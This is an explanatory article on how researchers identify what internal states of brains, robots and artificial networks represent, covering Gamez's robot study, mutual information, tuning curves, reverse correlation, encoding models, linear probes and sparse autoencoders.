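# Identifying representational states during active processing by correlating internal states with input and output

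## What it means to identify a representational state

Identifying a representational state means working out which condition inside a system stands for which thing outside it. The system may be an animal's brain, a robot's controller or an artificial neural network. The usual method is to record the system's internal activity and its inputs and outputs over the same period, then look for parts of the internal activity that vary with parts of the input or output.

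The computer scientist David Gamez (2008) claimed in his University of Essex doctoral thesis, *The Development and Analysis of Conscious Machines*, that representations are easiest to identify while the system is handling a stimulus that is present, and hard to identify once the stimulus has gone.

For example, Gamez built a network of 17,544 simulated neurons to steer the eye of SIMNOS, a virtual robot, in a scene with one red cube and one blue cube. The incoming data are the images from the eye's camera, and the outgoing data are the commands that pan and tilt the eye. For the internal states between them, Gamez used the firing of each simulated neuron, though he could have used voltages, average firing rates or the contents of the computer's memory. The eye could view only one cube at a time, so a command to turn it also changed what the camera picked up next.

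He wanted to describe what such a robot might be conscious of. People can report their experiences, but most machines in this field had no language, so he had to start from measurements. He planned to catalogue what the robot's internal states represent, then apply a theory of consciousness (he tried three) to predict which of those states would be conscious. The catalogue doesn't depend on any assumptions about consciousness, so it is just as useful to someone who thinks the robot has no experiences.

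### The definition and its breadth

Gamez uses "mental states" to mean the states of whichever part of a system someone is analysing for consciousness, which could even be a liver. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in the interdisciplinary review *Use and usability*, prefer "internal state" as a neutral name for a measured condition that may or may not represent anything. With that term substituted, Gamez's definition is that an internal state is representational if it has a functional (statistical) or effective (causal) connection to other internal states, or to the data entering or leaving the system. The state must also be distinct from what it represents, but it need not resemble it.

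The definition includes outgoing data because a system may represent its own movements. If a neuron in the robot fires whenever the eye turns left, whatever the camera is pointing at, an observer who compared internal states only with camera images might leave that neuron out of the catalogue. The definition also includes other internal states, to cover representations built on other representations. If some neurons respond to lines, and another neuron responds to the combination of lines that a cube produces, Gamez counts that neuron as representing both the line-detecting states and the cube.

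He acknowledges that this definition is very broad. Even a stone qualifies, because striking it makes it vibrate inside for a moment in a way that depends on the blow. On this view, a person differs from a stone in having a larger and more complex repertoire of internal states. For example, light produces a vast range of internal states in a person but almost none in a stone.

He does think that some states fall outside, and suggests spontaneous neuron activity and the states that regulate breathing as likely cases. The breathing example is odd, because neurons that regulate breathing drive muscles, and a command to a muscle looks like outgoing data on his own terms. Spontaneous activity is a better candidate, if it really does vary independently of everything else.

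Baker and colleagues describe a similar notion as the least restrictive in use across the three fields. Under this notion, any internal state that carries information about something represents that thing, so a person's heart rate represents their level of excitement. They add a condition that Gamez leaves out, that the dependence must not be spurious. They also point out the awkward consequence that causes represent their effects, as well as the other way round. Many philosophers and cognitive scientists therefore require more, for instance that the system use the information. The broad notion is practical in one respect, because an observer can check whether a state meets it without first determining the system's goals.

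### Functional and effective connection

*Organization, development and function of complex brain networks* (Sporns, Chialvo and colleagues, 2004) is the source of the two kinds of connection used in the definition. Gamez extended them from links between neurons to links between an internal state and the system's input or output data.

A functional connection is a statistical dependence between two things, whatever its cause. An observer can test for one by checking whether the two vary independently, "without any commitment to how that connection was caused" (*Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling*). An effective connection is a causal influence of one thing on another. An experimenter can show it by disturbing the first thing and seeing whether the second changes, or can infer it, with less certainty, from the order in which events occur.

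Suppose a neuron in the robot tends to fire when the red cube is in view. Counting how often the two occur together is enough to establish the functional connection, but three causal explanations fit the count. The image of the cube may drive the neuron, the neuron may bring the cube into view, or some third thing may drive both. The second explanation is realistic if the eye can move. If the red cube sits on the right, a neuron that turns the eye to the right will correlate with red images even if no signal from the camera reaches it.

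Functional connections also tend to outnumber effective ones. Suppose the camera drives an internal neuron and that neuron drives the eye. This chain has two direct influences, but all three pairs (camera and neuron, neuron and eye, camera and eye) are statistically dependent. *On nodes and modes in resting state fMRI* uses the same three-part chain to explain why maps of effective connection between brain regions are much sparser than maps of functional connection. A catalogue of representational states that includes either kind of connection will therefore be long, and many of its entries will record indirect links.

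### The procedure and the claim

In Gamez's general procedure, the observer shows the system many different stimuli, records what happens inside it each time, and then checks which internal states are connected, statistically or causally, to which stimuli. *From baconian to popperian neuroscience* (Gamez, 2012) describes a similar standard practice with brains, in which researchers present a set of stimuli and identify the internal states that co-vary with them.

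Choosing the stimuli takes most of the work. In his thesis, Gamez suggests starting with points, lines and edges and working up to faces and houses. The observer would then combine the visual tests with sounds and other sensations, and repeat them while the system does different things, such as looking left or moving forward, because a stimulus's effect on a system's internal states can depend on what the system is doing at the time. Twenty shapes in ten colours at ten eye positions make 2,000 conditions, even without sounds, and Gamez concedes that the full set of tests soon becomes unmanageable even for a moderately complex system. He suggests sampling from the set, automating the tests by feeding simulated input to the sensors, and using common sense to rule out some of the tests. If the system learns, its representations may change over time, so the observer has to repeat the tests at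 intervals or freeze the learning during testing.

He argues that identifying representational states is easiest "when the system is actively processing information from its environment", because the observer can then measure the internal states and correlate them with the data. The same states may later become active with no stimulus present, which he compares to imagination. If the system has language, the observer can ask what it is imagining. Without such a report, he writes, "unclassified" representational states are difficult to identify.

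If an observer has already matched a neuron with a red cube, they have at least a label to try when the neuron fires in the dark. A state is harder to identify if nobody matched it with anything while the stimulus was present.

### Measuring a connection in bits

To look for a functional connection, an observer needs a number that is zero when two things are independent and grows as they become more dependent. Gamez used mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For a stimulus S and a response R, the formula is:

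I(S;R) = Σ p(s,r) × log₂ [ p(s,r) / ( p(s) × p(r) ) ]

The sum runs over every combination of a stimulus s and a response r. Here p(s,r) is how often the two occur together, and p(s) × p(r) is how often they would occur together if they were independent. When the two frequencies are equal, the logarithm is zero and the combination adds nothing to the sum.

Suppose the robot sees a red cube on half the trials and a blue cube on the other half. One neuron fires on 80% of the red trials and 20% of the blue ones, so it fires on half of all trials.

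| Combination | How often it occurs | How often if independent | Contribution in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red, neuron fires | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.271 |
| Red, neuron silent | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.132 |
| Blue, neuron fires | 0.10 | 0.25 | −0.132 |
| Blue, neuron silent | 0.40 | 0.25 | +0.271 |

The contributions add up to about 0.28 bits. A neuron that fired on every red trial and no blue one would give 1 bit, and a neuron that fired equally often for both would give none. An observer who guessed "red" whenever the neuron fired and "blue" whenever it stayed silent would be right four times out of five. Because a coin toss would already be right half the time, the neuron gives less information than that accuracy may suggest.

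Mutual information also detects dependences that an ordinary correlation coefficient misses. For example, suppose an eye points left, centre or right equally often, and a neuron fires only when the eye points to the centre. If we code the three positions as −1, 0 and 1, the linear correlation between position and firing is zero. The mutual information is 0.92 bits, which is all the information that the neuron's firing carries.

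When Gamez applied the formula to his network, he fired a random 20% of the neurons in the visual input layer at each time step, over roughly 10,000 steps, instead of showing the network cubes. He wanted a complete map, and in normal running the network went through only a small selection of its possible states. For pairs of one input neuron and one internal neuron, he then counted how often both fired, only one fired or neither did. At that rate of firing, two neurons that always agree share 0.72 bits, which is the maximum. The two layers wired directly from the visual input came close to it.

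Another layer, which he called "Emotion", showed no mutual information above 0.1 bits, the cut-off he needed because the mutual information between two neurons is rarely exactly zero. This layer receives signals from the red-sensitive and blue-sensitive layers and controls whether the eye is free to move. He thought its internal feedback probably made its activity largely independent of the input. The noise may also have contributed, because it activated the red and blue halves of the input together, whereas in normal running red input switches the layer on and blue input switches it off. A measure that takes input neurons one at a time could also miss a layer that responds to the combined activity of many.

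Mutual information by itself establishes only a functional connection. Gamez argues that his set-up came close to measuring effective connections as well, because he drove the input neurons at random and switched off every other source of noise, which left the internal neurons with little else to depend on. He also calculated mutual information at several delays. A common cause is the likelier explanation if two neurons share the most information at the same instant. If one neuron's firing best matches the other's firing two steps earlier, a causal influence becomes more plausible, though a common cause that reaches them after different delays would produce the same pattern.

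### Encoding and decoding

Mutual information measures how strongly states and stimuli are related, but it doesn't predict any particular state or stimulus. For that, researchers can build models that predict the state from the stimulus or the stimulus from the state.

An encoding model predicts the internal state from the stimulus. For the robot, it could be a rule that takes the colour and position of a cube and returns the probability that a given neuron will fire.

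A decoder uses a system's internal state to predict the stimulus or the system's behaviour. Researchers call a decoder a probe when they apply it to an artificial network. The "brain reading" that Gamez mentions in his 2012 article is decoding, since it uses statistical links between stimuli and brain scans to predict what is in a person's mind.

The two directions can give quite different impressions of the same neuron. If red cubes appear on only one trial in ten, the encoding model of the neuron that fires on 80% of red trials and 20% of blue trials doesn't change. But the neuron now fires for a red cube on 8% of all trials and for a blue cube on 18%, so when it fires, the chance that the cube is red is only about 31%.

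## Matching internal states to incoming data

An observer who controls what a system sees or hears can match its internal states to that input in several ways, depending on how much the observer already suspects. An observer who thinks a neuron responds to the tilt of a line can vary the tilt and measure the response. If they have no idea what drives the neuron, they can show random noise and check which patterns came before its spikes, the brief electrical pulses that neurons send to one another. With recordings from thousands of neurons, they can train a model to learn how the neurons' activity depends on the stimulus.

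### Tuning curves

A tuning curve shows how strongly one internal state responds to each value of one feature. To measure one for orientation, the observer shows a bar at several angles, many times each and in random order, and keeps its size and brightness fixed. A neuron's response to the same bar varies from one showing to the next, so the observer averages the responses at each angle and compares them with the baseline, which is the neuron's activity when the screen is blank. Suppose a neuron has a baseline of 2 spikes per second and gives these averages:

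| Angle of the bar | 0° (horizontal) | 45° | 90° (vertical) | 135° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spikes per second | 2 | 6 | 14 | 6 |

The curve peaks at vertical, and a horizontal bar makes no difference. A common summary is the orientation selectivity index, which is 0 for a neuron that responds equally at every angle and 1 for a neuron that responds at only one:

OSI = | Σ r(θ) × e^(2iθ) | / Σ r(θ)

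Here r(θ) is the average response at angle θ. The formula treats each response as an arrow of length r(θ) that points at angle 2θ, because a bar turned by 180° looks the same. In the example, the arrows for 45° and 135° cancel, and the arrows for 0° and 90° partly cancel, leaving a length of 12. Dividing by the total response of 28 gives an index of 0.43.

Hubel and Wiesel (1959), in *Receptive fields of single neurones in the cat's striate cortex*, reported orientation tuning, where a cell's firing depends on the angle of a visual stimulus. They recorded single cells in the part of the cat's cortex that first receives visual signals. They moved a small spot of light around and marked where it raised or lowered a cell's firing. The area where light affects firing is the cell's receptive field. They then turned a slit of light, 1° wide and 8° long, to different angles over the middle of the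 field. One cell fired strongly for a vertical slit and not at all for a horizontal one. A large spot covering the whole field also had no effect.

The map of the cell's receptive field explained these results. Light raised the cell's firing in a central region and lowered it on either side. A vertical slit fitted the central region, whereas a horizontal slit covered only a small part of it and more of the flanks.

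Hubel and Wiesel studied 45 cells thoroughly, for two to nine hours each. They published traces of individual responses instead of averaged curves, and the differences were large enough to see by eye. They warned that their electrodes might have missed small cells and cells that are silent without a stimulus. They also gave the cats a drug that kept their eyes still, so a cell could not match an image by turning the eye towards it, as a neuron in the robot could.

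Some features, such as a person's identity, can't be varied along a scale. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, looked for neurons that respond to particular people, animals, objects or buildings. They studied eight epilepsy patients whose doctors had already implanted electrodes in and around the hippocampus, a region important for memory, to locate the source of their seizures. In the first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures, six times each, for one second at a time. In a later session, the researchers showed three to eight different pictures of each person, animal, object or building whose picture had produced a response.

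To decide what counted as a response, they counted the spikes between 300 and 1,000 milliseconds after a picture appeared, and took the median of the six showings. The median had to exceed the average baseline by more than five standard deviations, and it had to be at least two spikes. Of 993 units, 132 met this criterion for at least one picture. (A unit is one neuron, or a few neighbours whose spikes the researchers couldn't tell apart.)

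The best-known unit responded to all seven pictures that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It responded very weakly or not at all to the patient's other 80 pictures, including those of Aniston with Brad Pitt. The unit was almost silent at baseline, so the threshold of five standard deviations above the average was only 0.82 spikes. A single spike would have passed it, so the criterion's other requirement, a minimum of two spikes, was stricter.

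Quian Quiroga and colleagues then checked whether the match with one person could be a coincidence. They measured how well the unit's spike counts separated the seven Aniston pictures from the rest, and did the same for 99 sets of seven pictures chosen at random. The unit separated none of the random sets as well. Of the 132 responsive units, 51 passed this test for some person, animal, object or building, and chance alone would produce about one.

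The researchers didn't conclude that the unit responds only to Aniston. A patient can see only a tiny fraction of all possible pictures in half an hour. If each unit responded to just one person in the world, the researchers would have been very lucky to include that person among roughly 90 pictures, so the unit probably also responds to things they never showed. Deciding how to label the unit is harder than establishing that it responds. The study set aside a few cells that responded only after the picture had gone.

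### Reverse correlation

A tuning curve can test only features the observer chose in advance. Reverse correlation relies less on guesswork, because the observer presents random noise and uses the neuron's spikes to identify which parts of the noise affect its firing. *Maximally Informative "Stimulus Energies" in the Analysis of Neural Responses* traces the method to work by de Boer and his co-workers on auditory neurons.

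The observer shows noise that changes from moment to moment and records when the neuron fires. For each spike, the observer saves the stretch of noise that came just before it, and then averages all these stretches. The result is the spike-triggered average:

STA = (1/n) × Σ s(tᵢ)

Here n is the number of spikes, and s(tᵢ) is the stimulus just before spike i, written as a list of numbers such as the brightness of each patch of the screen.

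Suppose the screen has only two patches, left and right, and each is randomly bright (+1) or dark (−1) on every frame. The neuron's chance of firing is 0.5 + 0.3 × left − 0.1 × right. The observer doesn't know this rule. The two weights, 0.3 and −0.1, are the neuron's linear filter, and the observer wants to recover the ratio between them. Over 400 frames, the results would be about:

| Left patch | Right patch | Frames | Chance of a spike | Spikes |
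|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 100 | 0.7 | 70 |
| +1 | −1 | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| −1 | +1 | 100 | 0.1 | 10 |
| −1 | −1 | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

The average left value before a spike is (70 + 90 − 10 − 30) / 200 = 0.6. The average right value is (70 − 90 + 10 − 30) / 200 = −0.2. The ratio is 3 to −1, which matches the neuron's filter.

The example works because the two patches vary independently. In natural images, neighbouring points tend to have similar brightness. If the two patches match on 80% of the frames, the same neuron gives averages of 0.48 and 0.16. The right-hand value now has the wrong sign, so an observer would conclude that light on the right excites the neuron when it inhibits it. Since the observer knows how strongly the patches correlate, they can recover the original 0.6 and −0.2 with a standard correction, multiplying the averages by the inverse of the stimulus's covariance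 matrix.

A further difficulty is that a real neuron's firing usually isn't a simple weighted sum of its input. *Spike-triggered covariance* (Samengo and Gollisch, 2012) uses a linear-nonlinear model, in which the neuron first applies its filter to the stimulus and a fixed curve then converts the result into a chance of firing. If the neuron has a single filter, the spike-triggered average recovers it when the stimulus noise is spherically symmetric, meaning that all stimuli of the same overall strength are equally likely, whatever their pattern. Noise meets this condition if each patch's brightness is drawn independently from the same bell curve.

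Averaging the stimuli that make a neuron fire can misestimate its filter if the noise has only two values, bright (+1) and dark (−1). Suppose a neuron computes 3 × left − right and fires only if the result is above 3. It then fires only when the left patch is bright and the right patch is dark, so the average is +1 for the left and −1 for the right. The two patches look equally important, even though the left one has three times the weight. With Gaussian noise, the average would approach the true ratio, because every stimulus has an equally common mirror image that produces the same filter output but reverses everything else about the pattern. These other parts cancel in the average, leaving only the filter. Samengo and Gollisch point out that more data doesn't remove the error caused by an unsuitable stimulus.

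Spike-triggered averaging also works only if the average differs from zero, as *Estimating Receptive Fields from Responses to Natural Stimuli with Asymmetric Intensity Distributions* notes. This is a problem for complex cells in the visual cortex, because the standard model of them responds equally to a pattern and to its negative. A neuron that fires whenever two patches of the stimulus match, whether both are bright or both are dark, has a spike-triggered average of exactly zero. Spike-triggered covariance can still reveal the dependence, because it compares how the stimulus varies before spikes with how it varies overall. The patches always match before this neuron's spikes but match only half the time over the whole recording.

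An observer can check that a result isn't a fluke by deliberately breaking the link between noise and spikes. *Neurons in the thalamic reticular nucleus* describes a spike-triggered covariance analysis repeated a thousand times with a neuron's spikes shuffled in time, to find the range of results to expect from chance alone.

Another advantage of random noise is that a reliable match between the noise and spikes is evidence of an effective connection as well as a functional one, though the influence may pass through many other cells. Gamez also relied on this when he drove his network's input at random.

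### Encoding models and decoders for whole populations

A single neuron may respond weakly or ambiguously to a stimulus that researchers can identify quite well from the combined activity of many neurons. They therefore fit an encoding model or a decoder to many internal states at once, which risks overfitting. A decoder with 1,000 adjustable weights can learn to label 100 recordings perfectly even if the labels are random, so researchers fit it on one set of recordings (the training data) and test it on another (the held-out data).

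Haxby, Gobbini and colleagues (2001), in *Distributed and Overlapping Representations of Faces and Objects in Ventral Temporal Cortex*, used a very simple decoder of this kind. Six people looked at faces, cats, houses, chairs, scissors, shoes, bottles and nonsense pictures during functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). fMRI divides the brain into small blocks of tissue called voxels and measures the changes in blood oxygen that follow neural activity in each one. The researchers split each person's scanning runs into even and odd runs and calculated the pattern of voxel responses to each category in each half.

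To tell chairs from shoes, for example, they correlated the chair pattern from the even runs with both the chair pattern and the shoe pattern from the odd runs. The comparison counted as correct if the two chair patterns matched better than the chair and shoe patterns did. They got 96% of these comparisons right, compared with 50% expected from guessing. When they excluded the voxels that responded most strongly to either of the two categories, accuracy fell only to 94%. An observer who looked only for the strongest response to each category would have missed most of this information.

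They also reanalysed an earlier experiment to test whether the patterns merely reflected low-level properties of photographs, such as brightness or contrast. This seems unlikely, because patterns for photographs of faces, houses and chairs matched patterns for line drawings of the same categories in 96% of comparisons. The task was still fairly easy, since the decoder only had to choose between two known categories and each pattern combined many pictures.

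Encoding models have a harder job, since they must predict the activity itself. Even a perfect model would make errors, because the same stimulus produces a slightly different response each time. Researchers estimate the best possible score, or noise ceiling, by showing some of the test stimuli repeatedly. If S is the variance in the response that comes from the stimulus, E is the variance that comes from noise, and the researchers average N repeats, the highest possible correlation between prediction and response is:

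ceiling = √( S / (S + E/N) )

If a neuron's noise variance is four times its stimulus variance, ten repeats give a ceiling of 0.85. A model that reaches a correlation of 0.60 has a normalised score of 0.60 / 0.85, or about 0.71. Researchers may also drop neurons that respond too unreliably. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* analyses 14,504 of the 29,608 mouse neurons recorded, so its results apply to the more reliable half.

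In *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025) built one of the largest encoding models so far. They trained the core of an artificial network on about 66,000 neurons from eight mice, which had watched more than 900 minutes of natural video in total. To apply the model to a new mouse, they kept the core fixed and fitted only the parts specific to that animal. These parts account for where the mouse is looking and how its running and pupil size affect the responses, and they determine which of the core's outputs best predict each neuron's activity.

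One of the new animals was the mouse in the MICrONS project, which recorded more than 70,000 neurons in a cubic millimetre of visual cortex and then mapped the same tissue with electron microscopes. Each of its 14 recordings contained only about 42 minutes of training data. With the shared core, the median neuron's normalised correlation on held-out videos ranged from 0.58 to 0.76 across recordings, compared with 0.48 to 0.65 for models trained from scratch on a single recording. In four other mice, the shared core also improved predictions for kinds of stimulus absent from the training data, such as moving dots and drifting stripes.

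A high score doesn't identify any representation by itself. The model predicts when a neuron will fire, but it is a large artificial network, nearly as hard to interpret as the tissue it imitates. Its main advantage is that observers can test it as often as they like. Wang and colleagues therefore measured orientation tuning in both real mice and the model. Among neurons with a selectivity index above 0.5 in the model, the preferred orientations typically differed by 4° between the two. With the cut-off at 0.3, which would include the neuron in the earlier example, they differed by 7°. This agreement is impressive because the model had never trained on the test patterns. But only 43% of neurons passed even the lower cut-off, and the mice were passively watching a screen with their heads fixed in place.

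More recordings would probably help. In *OmniMouse*, Willeke, Turishcheva and colleagues (2026) trained models on recordings of more than 2.3 million neurons from 73 mice. Accuracy kept improving as they added data, while the gains from making the model larger levelled off.

Large encoding models also exist for human fMRI. In *TRIBE*, d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues (2025) predicted the brain activity of four people as they watched films and episodes of *Friends*. They entered the model in a contest whose organisers withheld the brain responses to the final test films (*Predicting Brain Responses To Natural Movies With Multimodal LLMs*, 2025). The correlation between predicted and measured activity averaged 0.32 for a new season of *Friends* and 0.21 for films unlike the training material. d'Ascoli and colleagues used films that each person had seen twice to estimate the noise ceiling, and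 report a normalised correlation of 0.54 after adjusting for it. They describe this as 54% of the explainable variance, but variance explained scales with the square of the correlation, so the figure is closer to 30%.

They also tested what kind of information each region responds to by giving the trained model only the pictures, only the sound or only the words, and checking which input best predicted the region's responses. Pictures did best at the back of the brain, sound near the auditory areas, and words in large parts of the parietal and frontal lobes. This matches each region to a type of input, which is much coarser than matching it to a particular feature.

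### The same methods in artificial networks

In an artificial network, the observer can read the activation of every unit at every step. The same input usually produces the same activations, so there is little noise to average away. Tuning curves and reverse correlation also work here. For example, *Emergence of sparse coding, balance and decorrelation* mapped the receptive fields of simulated visual neurons by showing them 100,000 images of random noise. For each neuron, it averaged the images, giving more weight to those that made the neuron fire faster.

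For language models, a common tool is the linear probe. Suppose an observer wants to know whether a layer of the network represents the language of a text. They collect French and English texts, run each through the network, and save the layer's activations as a list of numbers h. They then fit a weight for each unit, w, and a constant, b, so that this formula gives the probability that the text is French:

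p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

If a layer had three units with activations 1.5, −0.5 and 2.0, the weights were 1.0, 0.5 and −0.2, and the constant was −0.3, the sum would be 0.55 and the probability would be 63%. The observer then tests the probe on held-out texts.

Researchers keep the probe linear to limit what it can compute itself. A powerful nonlinear decoder could learn to recognise French from the raw letters, so its success would reveal little about what the network had already computed. Even a linear probe can succeed for uninteresting reasons, so probes need controls.

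Wang and colleagues applied the same kind of linear classifier to their model of the mouse cortex, but used the model's learned weights instead of its activations. From the 512 weights that link each neuron to the core, the classifier predicted which of four visual areas the neuron belonged to with 68% accuracy (chance was 25%) and which of 11 anatomical types it was with 32% accuracy (chance was 9%). The types lie at different depths, and recording quality changes with depth, so the classifier might have relied on differences in recording quality. The researchers compared it with a classifier that used only depth, and found that adding the weights significantly improved the predictions.

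Training a probe requires choosing a feature first. Observers without one in mind can search for the inputs that most activate a unit. They run a large collection of texts or images through the network, rank them by the unit's activation, and look at what the top ones have in common. They can also start from random noise and adjust it step by step to raise the activation, producing an artificial image that activates the unit strongly. The top inputs can be misleading because they show only the extreme end of the unit's range. A unit whose 20 strongest responses are all to French text may also respond more weakly to many other things.

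Researchers can test an artificial image directly on real neurons. *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields* describes a procedure for this called an inception loop. The researchers recorded the responses of mouse neurons to 5,100 natural images, trained a network to predict those responses, used the network to create new images, and showed them to the same neurons. This is a stricter test than a held-out set of ordinary images because the researchers choose the stimuli to test what the model has learned about each neuron.

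Both approaches run into trouble when one unit takes part in representing several unrelated things. Suppose a layer with only two units has to represent three kinds of text:

| Kind of text | Unit 1 | Unit 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 2 | 0 |
| Legal | −1 | 1.73 |
| Computer code | −1 | −1.73 |

If unit 1 is at −1, the input could be legal text or code. Legal text corresponds to a particular combination of the two units, rather than to either one alone.

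Researchers look for such combinations with a sparse autoencoder, a second network trained on the activations of the first. It rewrites each list of activations as a much longer list of numbers, most of which are zero for any given input, and then rebuilds the original activations from the longer list. Researchers call each number in the longer list a feature, even though it's an internal state and not a property of the text, so the full name "sparse autoencoder feature" avoids confusion. A common training procedure minimises:

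(size of the rebuilding error)² + λ × (sum of the feature activations)

The first term keeps the longer list faithful to the original activations. The second penalises using many features at once, and the observer sets the strength of that penalty with λ.

In the two-unit example, a good solution has three features, one for each row of the table. To compute each feature, the autoencoder multiplies the activations by that feature's weights, adds the products and replaces the total with zero if it is negative. The weights are (1, 0) for French, (−0.5, 0.87) for legal text and (−0.5, −0.87) for code. A French text gives totals of 2, −1 and −1, which become 2, 0 and 0. Likewise, legal text and code each activate only their own feature.

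The solution depends on the three kinds of text rarely occurring together. If a French contract produced the sum of the French and legal activations, both features would have a value of 1 instead of 2, and the reconstructed activations would be half the correct size.

A sparse autoencoder feature has no label at first. The observer reads the inputs that activate it most, writes a description such as "French text", and checks the description on new texts. The observer should check both how often French texts activate the feature and how many of the texts that activate it are French. Even if nearly every French text activates the feature, most of the texts that activate it may not be French, just as most of the cubes that triggered the robot's neuron weren't red when red cubes were rare. The observer's choices also affect the result. For example, a larger autoencoder may split "French text"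 into several narrower features, and the training procedure doesn't guarantee that any of them matches a category people would recognise.

### What each kind of recording can resolve

The methods above can only find what the recording captures. The studies in this section differ greatly in this respect:

| Recording | What one measurement covers | How often | How much at once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrodes (Quian Quiroga and colleagues) | Voltage near a few neurons, later sorted into spikes | 28,000 times a second | About 47 units per session |
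| Calcium imaging (Wang and colleagues) | Light from one neuron | 6 or 7 times a second | Roughly 8,000 to 10,000 neurons per mouse |
| fMRI (d'Ascoli and colleagues) | Blood oxygen, averaged over one of 1,000 regions | Every 1.49 seconds | The whole cortex |
| Full access to a network | Exact activation of one unit | Every step | Every unit |

Calcium imaging uses animals whose neurons contain a protein that glows when the cell is active. It covers far more cells than electrodes do, but it is too slow to separate individual spikes in a rapid burst.

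Electrodes have the finest timing, but even they can mix signals from neighbouring cells. *Invariance of Single Cells in Human MTL*, Quian Quiroga's supplement to the 2005 study, describes a unit that responded to pictures of the basketball player Kobe Bryant and was recorded on the same wire as the Aniston unit. The researchers could separate the two only because their spikes had different shapes. Otherwise they would have reported a single unit that responded to both celebrities.

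This kind of mixing is unavoidable with fMRI. The scans that Haxby and colleagues used had a resolution of about 3.5 millimetres, and a cube that size has a volume of 43 cubic millimetres. In the MICrONS mouse, one cubic millimetre contained about 60,000 reconstructed excitatory neurons. Human neurons are less densely packed, but each voxel still combines the activity of a very large number of them. fMRI also blurs activity over time. Haxby and colleagues showed pictures in 24-second blocks, one picture every two seconds, and took a scan every 2.5 seconds. They could identify the category of a block, but would have missed a response to one particular picture, like the one in the Aniston unit.

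Full access to a network avoids these problems, but it produces so many possible matches that some will look convincing by chance. If an observer tests a million units against 100 features, and each test has a 1% false-positive rate, about a million of the 100 million pairs will pass even if no real connection exists. Retesting those pairs on new inputs would cut this to about 10,000.

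## Which feature of the input a state represents

In an example from Gamez's 2012 article, a neuron that responds to a blue circle might be responding to the circle's colour, shape or size, or to the moment when it appeared. To narrow down the possibilities, the observer shows other shapes, and then circles of other colours and sizes. Gamez warns that the series of tests may never end. The observer also has to start again with every new brain, because learning gives each person different representations.

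### How the tests multiply

If the observer lists ten features, each with five possible values, there are 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Showing each one for one second would take 113 days, and showing each one ten times, to average out the variation in the neuron's responses, would take about three years. Hubel and Wiesel studied individual cells for nine hours at most.

The observer can save time by starting with the blue circle and changing one feature at a time, which needs only 41 stimuli. This can go badly wrong, though. Here is a neuron that fires for anything blue or circular:

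| | Blue | Red |
|---|---|---|
| Circle | fires | fires |
| Square | fires | silent |

Turning the blue circle red doesn't change the neuron's response, and neither does turning it into a square, so the observer would wrongly conclude that the neuron ignores both colour and shape. Testing every change of up to two features would reveal the mistake and would take 761 stimuli, or about 13 minutes at one per second. But this test could still miss a rule that combines three features, so every shortcut relies on an assumption about how complicated the rule can be. Even the full 113-day test wouldn't show whether the neuron responds to an eleventh feature that the observer never varied.

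### Separating features that go together

Features are often correlated in the stimuli. If 80% of the circles in a set of pictures are blue, but only 20% of the squares, a neuron that responds only to blue will look like a fairly good circle detector. A decorrelated stimulus set, in which each feature varies independently of the others, avoids this problem. If half the circles and half the squares are blue, the neuron fires for half of each and no longer looks like a circle detector. The observer can use a random sample of feature combinations instead of testing every one.

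Some features can't vary independently, however. The total light from a circle is its area multiplied by its brightness, so the total can't change while area and brightness both stay fixed. Decorrelated stimulus sets also contain combinations that rarely occur outside a laboratory, and a neuron's response to those may be a poor guide to what it normally does.

Another approach is to use natural stimuli and compare how well several encoding models predict the neuron's responses. Researchers usually score such models with R², the share of the variation in the responses that a model explains. For example, a colour model might score 0.40 on held-out pictures, a shape model 0.35, and a model with both 0.45. Adding colour to the shape model therefore raises the score by 0.10, while adding shape to the colour model raises it by 0.05. Either model can explain the other 0.30, so the comparison gives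 no reason to attribute it to one feature over the other. The true feature may also be missing from every model tested. Gamez points out that a potentially infinite number of models can fit the same data equally well.

Observers can also synthesise a stimulus that makes the neuron respond as strongly as possible, as the inception loop does with a network trained to imitate mouse neurons. This search can find stimuli that nobody would have thought to test. But the resulting image always has some colour, shape and size, even if some of these don't affect the response. If blue adds ten spikes to a neuron's response and a circle adds one, the best image is a blue circle, and the observer has to alter it to find out that colour matters more than shape. If a neuron responds equally to anything blue or circular, many stimuli are equally good, but a single search returns only one of them.

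The network used to design the images helps here because it can be tested quickly. At a thousand stimuli a second, testing all 9,765,625 combinations would take under three hours. The results apply to the real neuron only to the extent that the network matches it, and that match is hardest to trust for combinations unlike anything in the network's training data.

### Predicting the states from theory

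Gamez prefers to work out from theory which states to expect. For vision, he suggests using the retina's anatomy to describe mathematically how it turns a scene into spikes in the optic nerve. An observer who understood this conversion could interpret the spikes without testing thousands of stimuli, and could reconstruct the scene from them. An incorrect reconstruction would show that the theory was wrong. His article is an opinion piece with no worked example.

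In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (2024), Shai, Marzen and colleagues tried a related idea on transformers, the type of network behind most language models. They started from the process that generates the network's input, rather than from the network's anatomy, and calculated what an ideal predictor of that input would have to track.

One of their example processes repeats a three-step cycle. It emits a 0, then a 1, then a 0 or 1 at random. Someone who starts watching partway through doesn't know which step comes next and has to infer it from the symbols. Their belief consists of a probability for each step, which they update after each symbol x with Bayes' rule:

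b′(j) = [ Σ b(i) × P(x, j | i) ] / P(x)

The sum runs over every step i. Here b(i) is the old belief that step i comes next, P(x, j | i) is the chance that step i emits x and leads to step j, and P(x) is the overall chance of seeing x. Starting from equal probabilities, the beliefs develop like this:

| Symbols so far | "0" step next | "1" step next | Random step next | Chance that the next symbol is 0 |
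|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1/3 | 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
| 0, 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 |

In three of the four rows, the next symbol is equally likely to be 0 or 1, yet the beliefs differ. After seeing 0, 1, the watcher knows that a random symbol comes next, followed by a 0. A network that kept only the probabilities for the next symbol would lose this information and predict later symbols less accurately. The theory therefore predicts that a well-trained network will represent the belief itself.

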